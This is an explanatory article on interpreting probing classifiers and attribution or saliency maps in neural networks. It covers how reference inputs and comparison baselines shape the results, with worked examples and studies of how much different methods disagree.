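# How to interpret probing classifiers and saliency maps when there is no fixed baseline

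## What a probe and an attribution map report

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output, such as a sentiment label or the name of an object. It does this in stages called layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the previous layer, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list of numbers to the next. The list that one layer computes for one input is called an activation. In a small current language model, an activation holds about three thousand numbers for every word or word fragment, none of them labeled. Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers represent and which parts of an input led the network to its output.

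A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model trained to predict a property, such as the tense of a sentence, from the activations of a larger network. A feature attribution is a score for how much one part of an input, such as a word or a pixel, contributed to one of the network's outputs. An attribution map, or saliency map, shows these scores as a heat map over the input.

A probe yields an accuracy score for any property the researcher picks, and an attribution map shows bright spots on almost any image. It is hard to tell whether the accuracy is high, or what the spots are bright compared with. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) raise this problem as "Principle 0", which underlies their five principles for inferring mechanisms and holds that every such inference depends on the measurement behind it.

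### From activations to a held-out score

Belinkov (2021), in the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, writes the network under study as a function f, trained on a dataset D_O to map an input x to a predicted output ŷ. The activation of f at layer l is f_l(x). The probe g maps f_l(x) to ẑ, a prediction of some property z. In Belinkov's example, f labels texts by sentiment, while g predicts parts of speech, which f was not trained to output.

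The researcher starts with a probing dataset D_P, a set of inputs for which z is already known, runs each input through f with its weights frozen, and stores the activations at the chosen layer. The researcher then trains g on most of these activations and their labels. A linear probe, the most common kind, computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible value of z, using separate weights for each value, and picks the value with the highest sum. The researcher tests g on the remaining activations, and the share it labels correctly is its held-out accuracy. Many studies repeat this at every layer and plot accuracy against depth.

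Belinkov writes the resulting score as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P). The score depends on all four arguments, though people tend to quote it as a fact about f alone. A stronger probe, a larger D_P, or a D_P with easily guessed labels can raise it without any change in the network. Once the activations are stored, the procedure never uses the output y, so the probe's accuracy gives no information about whether f needed z for its own task. Belinkov also notes that researchers have taken good scores as signs of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of a property, often without defining these words.

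### The plain gradient map

The simplest attribution map for images comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Their network sorted photographs into 1,000 classes by computing a score S_c(I) for each class c and image I. They begin with an easier case, a model whose score is just a weighted sum of the pixels, S_c(I) = wᵀI + b. There the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to one particular image I_0 a weighted sum approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion), with weights

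w = ∂S_c/∂I, evaluated at I_0.

Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all of these derivatives in a single backward pass. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest in absolute value. The map's entry for the pixel in row i and column j is M_ij = max_k |w_ijk|, where k runs over the channels.

Suppose the derivatives of the class score for one pixel are 0.02 for red, −0.05 for green and 0.01 for blue. The map shows 0.05, the largest absolute value, so a very small change to the pixel's green value moves the score by 0.05 times that change. The map omits both the sign and the channel, so a viewer cannot tell that more green would lower the score. Simonyan and colleagues write that a large value marks a pixel that needs the least change to affect the score the most. They use the raw class score, before it is converted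 into a probability, because a class's probability can be raised just by lowering the scores of other classes. They give this reason when discussing a companion technique that generates an image to suit a class.

A gradient map measures only how sensitive the output is to a small change in each pixel, while most people looking at a heat map want to know how much each pixel contributed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows the difference with a function of one variable that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would give x no importance, although only x could have moved the output from 0 to 1. Saying that the output moved from 0 already assumes a starting point, which someone has to choose.

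### Three things called "baseline"

In the literature on attribution, "baseline" usually means this starting point, a reference input x′ that stands for "nothing there". Sundararajan and colleagues always define an attribution relative to some x′. They argue that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with a case in which the cause was absent. For image networks they propose a black image, which they call natural, though they grant that an image of pure noise signals the absence of objects just as well.

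It is hard to find an input that is neutral everywhere. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of attribution methods, describes the all-zero reference as the default in many implementations and "often pathological". *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk using blood sugar as one of its features. If the patient's blood sugar is 0, which would be fatal, an all-zero reference gives that feature a score of exactly zero, because the usual formula multiplies by the difference between the input and the reference. Black pixels also score zero against a black image, even where they make up the object. A blurred copy of the photograph avoids that problem but favours fine detail, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours barely changes under blurring. A random-noise reference can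 match some pixels by accident.

All of these maps are calculated correctly. The methods divide the difference f(x) − f(x′) among the features, so changing the reference input x′ changes the question being answered, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out. A variable can come out as "important" simply because its value is far from the reference.

In work on probes, "baseline" usually means the result a researcher compares the probe's score with. Belinkov imagines an experiment that returns 87.8 and asks, "Is that a high/low number?" Some studies compare with the score from always guessing the most common label. Others train the same probe on simpler representations (such as word vectors that ignore context), on a network with random weights, or on randomly assigned labels. Human performance, or a dedicated model trained to predict z directly from x, can serve as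 an upper reference point. The appropriate comparison depends on the claim. A score well above guessing supports the claim that the activations carry some information about z, but gives hardly any support to the claim that the network computed z.

"Baseline" can also mean ground truth, which here is independent knowledge of what the network computes or relies on, against which a reading could be marked right or wrong. Nobody has this for a network trained on ordinary data. The labels in a probing dataset are true of the texts but don't describe the network's computation, and human annotations of images have the same limit. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps and a colour segmentation step to draw boxes around objects, and entered a localisation contest. Their five guesses missed the right box for 46.4% of the test images, against 29.9% for the winner, which, unlike theirs, had trained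 on object locations. This is a respectable result for finding objects, but it can't show whether the network relied on the object, since a network may also use the surroundings. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a butterfly photograph in which their own method, integrated gradients, highlights the leaf as well. They turned to axioms because they could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish faults in an attribution method from faults in the network or from the side effects of altering the image.

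### An emotion probe and its comparisons

It is easiest to see how much depends on the comparison condition in a real case. In *From Encoding to Generation*, an October preprint, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) asked whether a language model's activations distinguish the emotions that people describe. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta with 28 layers on top of its input embeddings (the vectors that represent the words before any layer processes them). They ran 4,000 short descriptions of situations through the model, 400 for each of ten emotions. At every layer, they averaged the activations over the words to get one vector of 3,072 numbers per text.

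They put 80% of the texts into a training set and kept 20%, or 800 texts, for the test. They used cross-validation (training on four fifths of the training set, scoring on the remaining fifth, and rotating) to select layer 11 and the strength of the penalty on large weights. They scored the chosen linear probe on the held-out texts only after this selection, and it labelled 63.6% of them correctly. The comparisons are below, with margins calculated by subtraction.

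| Comparison condition | Accuracy | Margin of the layer-11 probe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, with ten equally common labels | 10.0% | 53.6 points |
| Same probe, shuffled training labels | 10.6% | 53.0 points |
| Nearest average activation, layer 11 | 52.1% | 11.5 points |
| Same kind of probe on input embeddings | 54.5% | 9.1 points |
| Classifier on weighted word counts | 54.6% | 9.0 points |

So the probe's margin is about 53 points over chance, or about 9 over the word-count classifier. That classifier doesn't use the language model. It uses only which words a text contains, with extra weight on words that are rare in the collection, and it covers more than four fifths of the distance from chance to the probe's score. This is unsurprising, since the preprint's "afraid" example contains the word "scared" and its "grateful" example contains "thankful". The probe on input embeddings scores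 almost the same as the word-count classifier, presumably because an average of word vectors also records vocabulary without word order.

Both margins are correct, but they support different claims. The 53-point margin shows that layer 11 carries information about the emotion label. The 9-point margin supports the more interesting claim that the model's layers make the emotion easier to read off than the words alone do. This smaller gap amounts to about 70 of the 800 test texts. It is unlikely to be an accident of which texts landed in the test set, because each accuracy has a sampling error of under two points.

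The gain also varies across pairs of emotions. Bollepally and colleagues trained a separate probe to distinguish each pair. For "devastated" against "sad", the activations gave 75.5% and the word counts 66.7%. For "afraid" against "terrified", the activations gave 60.3%, slightly less than the 61.4% from word counts. The 9-point gain depends on the particular probe as well as the layer 11 activations, as one would expect from Belinkov's notation. The third row of the table uses the same activations with a simpler classifier, which averages the training activations for each emotion and assigns a test text to the emotion with the nearest average. This classifier does worse than counting words.

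The study should be read with some caution because it covers one model and one random split, includes no probe on an untrained copy of the network, and still has a placeholder where the numbers should go in an appendix on a separate analysis. The authors acknowledge the limit that matters most here, which is that their probe shows emotion information is accessible but does not establish that the model uses it when it writes a reply.

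### Decodable or used, faithful or plausible

A property is decodable if a probe of a stated kind can predict it from the activations. It is used if changing that information in the activations changes the network's output. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states as a formal proposition that decodability does not imply use. The counterexample is a classifier whose representation contains two quantities, Z and M, but whose output depends only on Z. A probe can recover M, even though changing M does not change the output.

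Trained networks show the same gap. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count black shapes on a grid. The network splits each image into patches, each with its own activation. In the final layer, a linear probe could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from the activation of a single patch containing a shape. But replacing that activation with the corresponding one from an image with a different count did not change the network's answer, so the count was decodable at that location without being used there. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on such patches, yet swapping them could change the answer from one to two. Those patches therefore hold something that the network uses but a linear probe reads badly. A more flexible probe might do better, but Huang and Chang tried only linear ones. Their evidence comes from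 one small network and artificial images, with 20 pairs of images for the swaps. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) reports a similar split in a language model that infers how expert its conversation partner is. This attribute is most decodable at layer 8, where altering it has no effect on the output. That result also comes from only one model and 28 base conversations.

The corresponding distinction for explanations, including attribution maps, is between faithful and plausible ones. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. A faithful explanation can look wrong. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a network that screens molecules for drug activity, several atoms received identical scores despite having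 different neighbours, which made no chemical sense. They examined the architecture and found a defect that made the network treat those atoms identically, so the map was accurate.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe the opposite case, a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had no connection to how the model reached its answers. Better decisions therefore do not show that an explanation is faithful. People's ratings of the explanations do not show this either, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. In their example of a judge who reads an explanation alongside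 a prediction of reoffending, a convincing but false explanation may be worse than none.

Jacovi and Goldberg would rather researchers measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, than sort methods into faithful and unfaithful ones. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails.

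## How attribution scores depend on the reference input

A network can depend heavily on a pixel whose gradient is close to zero. This usually happens because of saturation. The class score rises steeply while there is little evidence for the class, then levels off once there is enough, like the earlier one-variable function that goes flat beyond x = 1. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows this in Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. As a photograph gradually fades in from black, the score for the correct class rises quickly at first and then barely changes. A gradient map computed at the finished photograph measures the slope on that plateau, where a small change to any pixel makes little difference to the score.

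### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues get around saturation by adding up the gradients over the whole climb. They draw a straight line from the reference input x′ to the actual input x,

γ(α) = x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1.

By the chain rule, the output changes along this line at the rate

df(γ(α))/dα = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i, with the derivatives taken at γ(α).

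Now integrate both sides from α = 0 to α = 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes the total change in the output, f(x) − f(x′). The right side is a sum with one term per feature, and integrated gradients uses each term as the score of its feature:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i(γ(α)) dα.

The scores therefore add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. For the flat function, with x′ = 0 and x = 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The integral is 1/2, and multiplying it by x − x′ = 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output, whereas the plain gradient gave zero.

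In practice, one replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the error below 5%, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise developers to check that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) and to use more points if they don't. This check can catch numerical error but not a badly chosen reference, because completeness holds for every x′.

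Sundararajan and colleagues give two pieces of advice for choosing x′. The output at x′ should be near zero, so that the scores can be read as shares of f(x). The reference should also contain no signal, because an input with signal can easily give a near-zero output too, by accident or by design. For example, a photograph of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed disturbance added can score zero for "elephant", but an attribution map for an elephant computed against that photograph could contain traces of the microscope. For text, they replace the word vectors with zeros. No actual text corresponds to this input, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word.

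### Shapley values and the meaning of "absent"

Another large family of attribution methods borrows from game theory. The Shapley value divides a payoff among players who earned it together. In attribution the d features are the players, and a value function v(S) gives the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The score of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

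where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The weights look forbidding, but they describe a simple procedure. Put the features in a random order, switch them on one at a time, note how much the output moves when feature i comes on, and average over all possible orders. The scores add up to the output with every feature present minus the output with none.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires v for all 2^d sets of features, so most software estimates them. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) surveys 24 algorithms for doing so. It also separates estimation from a more basic difficulty, which is that an ordinary model needs a value for every feature and can't run with one missing. Let x_S be the values of the features in S, and let R be the set of remaining features. There are three common ways to fill in values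 for the features in R.

- A fixed reference puts in the values from x′, so v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R).
- Independent draws take the values in R from the data without regard to x_S and average the output, so v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)].
- Conditional draws take the values in R only from cases that match x_S, so v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Independent draws give the same scores as averaging fixed-reference scores computed against many data points. They can produce unrealistic cases, such as a very tall person with the weight of a small child, on which the model's output may mean little. Conditional draws avoid such cases, but they can give credit to features the model never uses.

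*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an example in which an input the model doesn't use can still get a nonzero score. The model takes inputs x and y and outputs y². In nearly all of the data, x is 1 and y is 1 or 2 with equal probability, so the average output is about 2.5. In one very rare case, x and y are both 5 and the output is 25. Knowing either x = 5 or y = 5 is enough to identify this case, so either one raises the expected output from 2.5 to 25. Conditional Shapley values therefore split the increase of 22.5 evenly between the two inputs, and x gets 11.25. With a fixed reference or independent draws, x gets zero.

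The effect also appears with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model of disease progression to data from 442 diabetes patients. The fitting procedure set the coefficients of seven of the ten features to zero, but all seven still had nonzero conditional scores. An auditor could conclude from such scores that a lending model uses a protected characteristic when it doesn't. But someone who wants to know which facts about a patient are informative about the prediction may accept a score that credits one feature as a proxy for another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the conditional and independent versions agree only when the features are statistically independent.

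Conditional draws also require deciding which patients count as matches. When a measurement is continuous, probably no other patient has exactly the same value. Conditioning on any single feature then leaves only the patient in question, and every feature gets the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi saw this happen to all ten features after they added a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data. One can count nearby values as matches instead, but the scores then depend on how close the values must be, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to choose that cutoff.

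### A product of two variables

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ is small enough to work through by hand. Take the input (1, 1), where the output is 1.

With (0, 0) as the reference, the line to the input consists of the points (α, α). The derivative of f with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals α on this line, and its integral is 1/2. The difference x₁ − x₁′ is 1, so x₁ scores 1/2, and x₂ scores 1/2 by symmetry.

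With (1, 0) as the reference, x₁ has the same value in the reference and the input, so its difference and its score are both 0. The derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁, which is 1 all along the line, so x₂ scores 1.

With (2, 2) as the reference, the line consists of the points (2 − α, 2 − α). The derivative with respect to x₁ falls from 2 to 1 along this line, and its integral is 3/2. The input minus the reference is 1 − 2 = −1 for each variable, so each variable's score is −1 × 3/2 = −3/2.

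| Reference | Output at the reference | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | −3/2 | −3/2 | −3 |

Each sum equals 1 minus the output at the reference, as completeness requires. Depending on the reference, the same two values in the same function are scored as equally helpful, as one useless and one decisive, or as equally harmful. Each result is correct for its reference. For example, with (2, 2) as the reference, the output falls from 4 to 1, and both variables contribute to the fall.

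Switching to Shapley values doesn't remove the dependence on the reference. For a reference (a, b), the straight-line integral gives x₁ a score of (1 − a)(1 + b)/2. The Shapley calculation averages x₁'s effect over the two orders in which the inputs can change. If x₁ changes first, the output moves by b − ab, and if it changes second, by 1 − a. The average is again (1 − a)(1 + b)/2. So the two methods agree on this function for every fixed reference, and all the variation in the table comes from the reference.

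The advice to look for a reference with an output near zero excludes (2, 2), but it leaves infinitely many references that divide the credit differently. The references in the first two rows, (0, 0) and (1, 0), both have an output of exactly zero, and so does every other point on either axis.

### What different reference images do

The formula for integrated gradients includes the factor (x_i − x′_i), the difference between a pixel's value in the input and in the reference, so black pixels score zero against a black image. A map of a killer whale computed this way leaves out the black parts of the whale. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* lets readers choose another colour as the reference, and pixels of that colour then score zero instead.

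Moving each pixel to whichever end of the allowed range is farther away produces a reference that differs from the photograph everywhere. A dark grey pixel becomes white, and a light grey one becomes black. No pixel then loses its attribution because it matches the reference. But the result resembles a crude photographic negative in which the outline of the whale may still be visible, so it is hard to say that the reference contains no information.

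If the reference input is a blurred copy of the photograph, the scores divide up the difference between the network's output for the original and its output for the copy. That difference is small if the network can still recognise a whale in the copy. The researcher also has to choose how strongly to blur the photograph.

Random noise has no outline and no dominant colour. With uniform noise, where every pixel value is equally likely, the pixels that happen to match the photograph change with each draw. With Gaussian noise centred on the photograph, the researcher has to set the spread. If the spread is small, the reference stays close to the photograph, and the path between them may never leave the plateau that made the plain gradient uninformative.

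Using the average of all the training photographs as the reference input has the same weakness as using any other fixed image. Any pixel that matches the reference gets an attribution score of zero.

### The input-shift test

The meaning of a zero reference depends on how the data is encoded, even though zero looks like a natural choice. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model with height, weight and gender as inputs. If the code for "male" is 0, a zero reference gives a man's gender a score of 0. If the code is 1 and the model's coefficients change to match, the score is −10, although the two models make identical predictions for him. Using the average of each feature as the reference removes the discrepancy, but it compares him with a person who is half male and half female.

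*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) tests this problem with two networks. The first was trained on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The second takes the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so the values run from −1 to 0. If the shift is m, a first-layer unit that computes wᵀx + b needs only a new constant, b − wᵀm, to produce the same result as before. The later layers are identical. Both networks have an accuracy of 98.3%, and their outputs and gradients are the same for every digit. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should therefore produce the same saliency map for both.

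Plain gradients passed. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common way to sharpen a map, failed because the shifted input is one of the factors. Integrated gradients failed with the zero vector as its reference and passed with a black image, meaning one filled with the lowest pixel value in the data. The zero vector encodes a black image in the first network but a white one in the second, so in the second network the white strokes of a digit match the reference and get no credit, while the black background gets some.

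A black reference image does not work for every shift, though. Kindermans and colleagues next added a faint checkerboard to every digit, again adjusting the constants. Now integrated gradients failed with the black reference too, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps. They also designed a shift to make the gradient-times-input map of a chosen digit show a hand-drawn cat. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an input, passed or failed depending on the method used to make those maps. One method passed both the constant-shift and checkerboard tests. It was a variant of Deep Taylor decomposition, which sends the output score back through the network layer by layer, and it derives its reference from the covariance of the data.

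The test is harsher on integrated gradients than it needs to be. If the reference is shifted along with the data, from x′ to x′ + m, the difference between input and reference stays the same. The gradients along the line between them don't change either, so the scores stay the same whether m is a constant, a checkerboard or a picture of a cat. After the checkerboard shift, the image that represents "no digit" is the checkerboard, and a black image is an input the second network has never received. Sundararajan and Najmi include a requirement of this kind among their axioms. For example, converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit should not change the scores, provided that the reference temperature is converted too.

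So the failures come from defining the reference by its numerical values instead of by what it depicts. This is easy to fix when one knows how the data were prepared and can look at the reference. Kindermans and colleagues point out that it is much harder with sound and language, where nobody can check a map or a reference at a glance.

### Averaging over many references

If every single reference has a blind spot, one can use many. Expected gradients, which *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced, treats the training data as a pool of references. The score of feature i is the average

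EG_i = E[ (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i(x′ + α(x − x′)) ]

over training examples x′ and positions α between 0 and 1, both drawn at random. To estimate it, one draws an example and a position, computes one gradient, and repeats. The scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the training data. A black pixel can now get credit, because most of the training photographs have some other colour in that place.

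Averaging the scores over several references is different from using the average training image as a single reference. In the earlier example of f = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1), suppose the data are the two points (0, 0) and (2, 2). Their average is (1, 1), which is the input itself, so both scores against the average are zero. Averaging the two sets of scores from the table instead gives (1/2 − 3/2)/2 = −1/2 for each variable. These sum to −1, as they should, because the output is 1 and the average output over the data is 2.

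Expected gradients was designed to push a network towards attributions its developers want during training. Integrated gradients is too slow for that, as it takes hundreds of extra gradient calculations at every training step. With expected gradients, a single random reference per example can be enough, because the errors average out over many steps. But for a map of one photograph, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses 500 samples and finds that expected gradients converges more slowly than integrated gradients, since it has to average over references as well as over positions on the line between reference and input.

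This only postpones the problem, a concern raised in the same article, because the researcher now has to choose a distribution instead of an image, and that choice can change the scores. For example, someone explaining why a bank refused a loan could average over all past applicants or only over those the bank approved. A low income that is typical of applicants would get little weight in the first case and perhaps a lot in the second.

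*Local path integration for attribution* (2023) acknowledges that expected gradients reduces the dependence on one reference, but finds that it often overstates the importance of irrelevant background. This may be a side effect of fixing the blind spot. A patch of sky or grass also differs from most training photographs, so the factor (x_i − x′_i) is rarely small there, and any stray gradient shows up in the map.

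### A reference defined by the model's output

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines "no information" by the network's output, rather than by a hand-picked reference image. With 1,000 classes, the reference is the prediction that gives each class a probability of 0.001, which has the maximum entropy, or uncertainty.

The method starts at the photograph and works towards that prediction along a route between the two sets of probabilities. The square roots of a set of probabilities form a vector of length 1, so each prediction corresponds to a point on a sphere, and the route is the shortest arc between the two points. Martino and Tschiatschek divide the arc into steps. At each step they alter the image to move the network's prediction towards the next point on the arc, while limiting how far the prediction and the pixels may change at once. They then add up the gradients of the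 class score along the sequence of images, as integrated gradients does along its straight line.

This gives a principled way to choose a starting point, and it carries over to kinds of data with no obvious "black image". But many images can leave a network undecided, and which one the procedure reaches depends on the step limits and on penalties that keep the images smooth. The scores add up relative to that image, for which the network's prediction may still be some way from uniform. So they still depend on a reference image, although an algorithm chose it. The warning about the microscope applies here too, because an image that leaves the network undecided may still contain plenty that a person would recognise.

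A uniform prediction isn't always neutral either. If a test detects a disease in 1% of patients, a prediction of 50% implies a much higher risk than usual, so 1% is closer to neutral. Martino and Tschiatschek allow for other reference predictions when knowledge of the subject calls for them. They also suggest references that set up a deliberate contrast, such as a prediction that favours a particular rival class, or a tie between two classes.

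In a comparison with other methods on six ImageNet networks, this method improved most clearly on Magnitude Aligned Scoring and was competitive on infidelity and on measures based on altering pixels. This is only moderate evidence in its favour, because measures that alter pixels need their own fill value, which can affect the result.

### References from medicine and physics

Some fields already have a standard of comparison. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a repeating wave, and no living heart produces a trace of zeros. Cardiologists compare a trace with one recorded at rest. In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) therefore use a resting ECG as the reference for a network that infers physical activity, such as walking or running, from the trace.

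Getnet and colleagues first had to align their recordings, since two rarely begin at the same point in the heartbeat. If a peak in one lines up with a flat stretch in the other, the traces differ greatly at both peaks for reasons unrelated to exertion. The researchers slide the resting trace by up to one heartbeat and keep the position where it overlaps most with the trace under study. With this reference, the highest scores fall on the P and T waves, the small bumps before and after the main spike of each beat.

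This reference suits the task well because the network has to distinguish running from sitting. A cardiologist may also find the result plausible, though that doesn't make it faithful. The same reference could mislead in diagnosis. If a patient's T wave is inverted even at rest, the inversion appears in both traces, so the difference is close to zero and the map leaves out the abnormality. Comparing with a healthy person's ECG would reveal the inversion, but the map would also show harmless differences between the two people's hearts.

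In physics, the equations behind the data are sometimes known. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses the Lorenz-63 system, three equations for quantities x, y and z that produce chaotic motion and serve as a standard toy model of weather. A small network learned to forecast the state a short time ahead almost perfectly. The researchers could then calculate sensitivity and attribution scores for the equations themselves and compare them with the network's scores.

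The equations don't settle which explanation is right, because the researchers needed separate calculations for plain gradients, for methods with a built-in reference (such as gradient times input, which implicitly compares with zero) and for methods where the user picks the reference. They conclude that these families of methods address different questions and are not rival estimates of a single true explanation.

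Even zero is ambiguous in this system. In the equations, x = y = z = 0 is a state of rest. But the researchers subtracted the average from each quantity before feeding it to the network, as is standard practice, so an input of zeros means the average state in training. Both are reasonable references, and you need to know how the data were prepared to tell which one a zero stands for.

### A neutral input or a stated question

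Some researchers think a reference should be neutral, so they look for the input that best represents "nothing there". Sundararajan and colleagues lean this way when they write that a natural reference exists for most deep networks. Others treat the reference as part of the question being asked. On this view, "Why did the network classify this as a whale?" is incomplete until someone specifies the comparison, such as "rather than as a dolphin" or "rather than giving the output it gives for a blank picture".

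A fixed rule for choosing a neutral reference makes maps comparable across inputs and stops researchers from trying references until they get a map they like. The table for x₁·x₂ shows how much the choice of reference can change the scores. But nobody has found a rule that works in general. More than one input can produce an output of zero, the meaning of an all-zero input depends on the encoding, and a uniform prediction can itself be informative. Chen and colleagues accept that a neutral input may not exist for a given model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* claims more broadly that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and asks researchers to report theirs along with the map.

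The evidence favours treating the reference as part of the question, but some references don't match the question someone wants to ask. For example, zero blood sugar is a poor reference for a patient at risk, and so is a white image for a white digit. A researcher can keep the protection that a fixed rule would give by choosing the reference before seeing any maps and printing it next to the result.

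Banks face a version of this problem in which the question is clear from the start. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, consider the loss forecasts that American banks produce for regulators and for their accounts. The loan portfolio, the economic scenario and the models may all change between runs, and managers want to know how much each change contributed to the new forecast. The reference is therefore the previous run rather than a bank with no loans.

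Choosing a reference input doesn't fully determine the scores. To explain why a forecast changed, analysts usually swap in the new inputs one at a time and record how much each swap changes the forecast, but these amounts depend on the order of the swaps. Shapley values remove that dependence by averaging over all orders. With k inputs, this takes up to 2^k − 2 extra runs on mixtures of old and new inputs, and some mixtures can't be run, for instance when the new model needs data that the old portfolio file doesn't contain. Integrated gradients needs far fewer calculations, but it assumes that points between the two portfolios are meaningful inputs.

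Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also divide the same change in output differently. Suppose the function is min(x₁, x₂), the reference is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Along the straight line from the reference to the input, x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives x₁ the whole change of 1 and x₂ nothing. Shapley values average over both orders of changing the variables. In each order, the first change has no effect and the second gets all the credit, so each variable scores 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, call the preference between these two answers "somewhat subjective".

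## Why attribution methods disagree, and what has been proved about their limits

People who use attribution methods at work often meet conflicts like the one over min(x₁, x₂). For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. By disagreement they meant that two methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. All but one thought it pointless to compare raw scores across methods.

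### Measuring the disagreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into six measures. Four of them compare the k highest-scoring features in two explanations. Feature agreement is the share of these features that appear in both lists. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, sign agreement only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement only those with the same position and sign. The other two measures compare whole orderings. One is Spearman's rank correlation (1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones), and the other is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

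The study compared six methods. Four use gradients: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, and integrated gradients. The other two, LIME and KernelSHAP, use only the model's outputs. LIME fits a weighted sum to the outputs on altered copies of the input, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values with a similar fit. The data were criminal defendants' records (the COMPAS dataset, with 7 features), credit applications (with 20 features), sentences from news articles, and photographs.

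For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several defendants. On the news sentences, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of their top 11 words. For photographs, the results depended on whether the methods scored segments of the image or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored segments, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

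These figures also need to be compared with chance. Two random lists of 5 features out of 7 share 71% of their entries on average, so a high feature agreement on COMPAS means little. For the news sentences, the lists had 11 words, a quarter of the average sentence length, so random lists would share about 25%. The plain gradient and gradient times input shared 61%, well above that. Random orderings would give the same rank to only about 2% of the words, so even a rank agreement of just under 10% is better than chance, though the methods still disagree on most ranks.

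On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. This disagreement follows from the formulas. Take the model f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (0.1, 2), with (0, 0) as the reference. The gradient is 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so x₁ ranks first. Integrated gradients multiplies these values by each feature's distance from the reference, giving 0.3 and 2, so x₂ ranks first. Krishna and colleagues suggest that methods disagree more on complex models because each approximates the model badly in its own way. That may be part of the cause, but the order can reverse even in a linear model like this one, where both results are exact.

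Attributions from a single method can also disagree. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) examines how attributions for flood detection from radar images change with the way a researcher hides parts of the input.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7.0%. Their reasons included a method's theory or publication date (33%), a match with their own intuition (32%), and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Choosing by intuition favours explanations that seem plausible over those that are faithful to the model.

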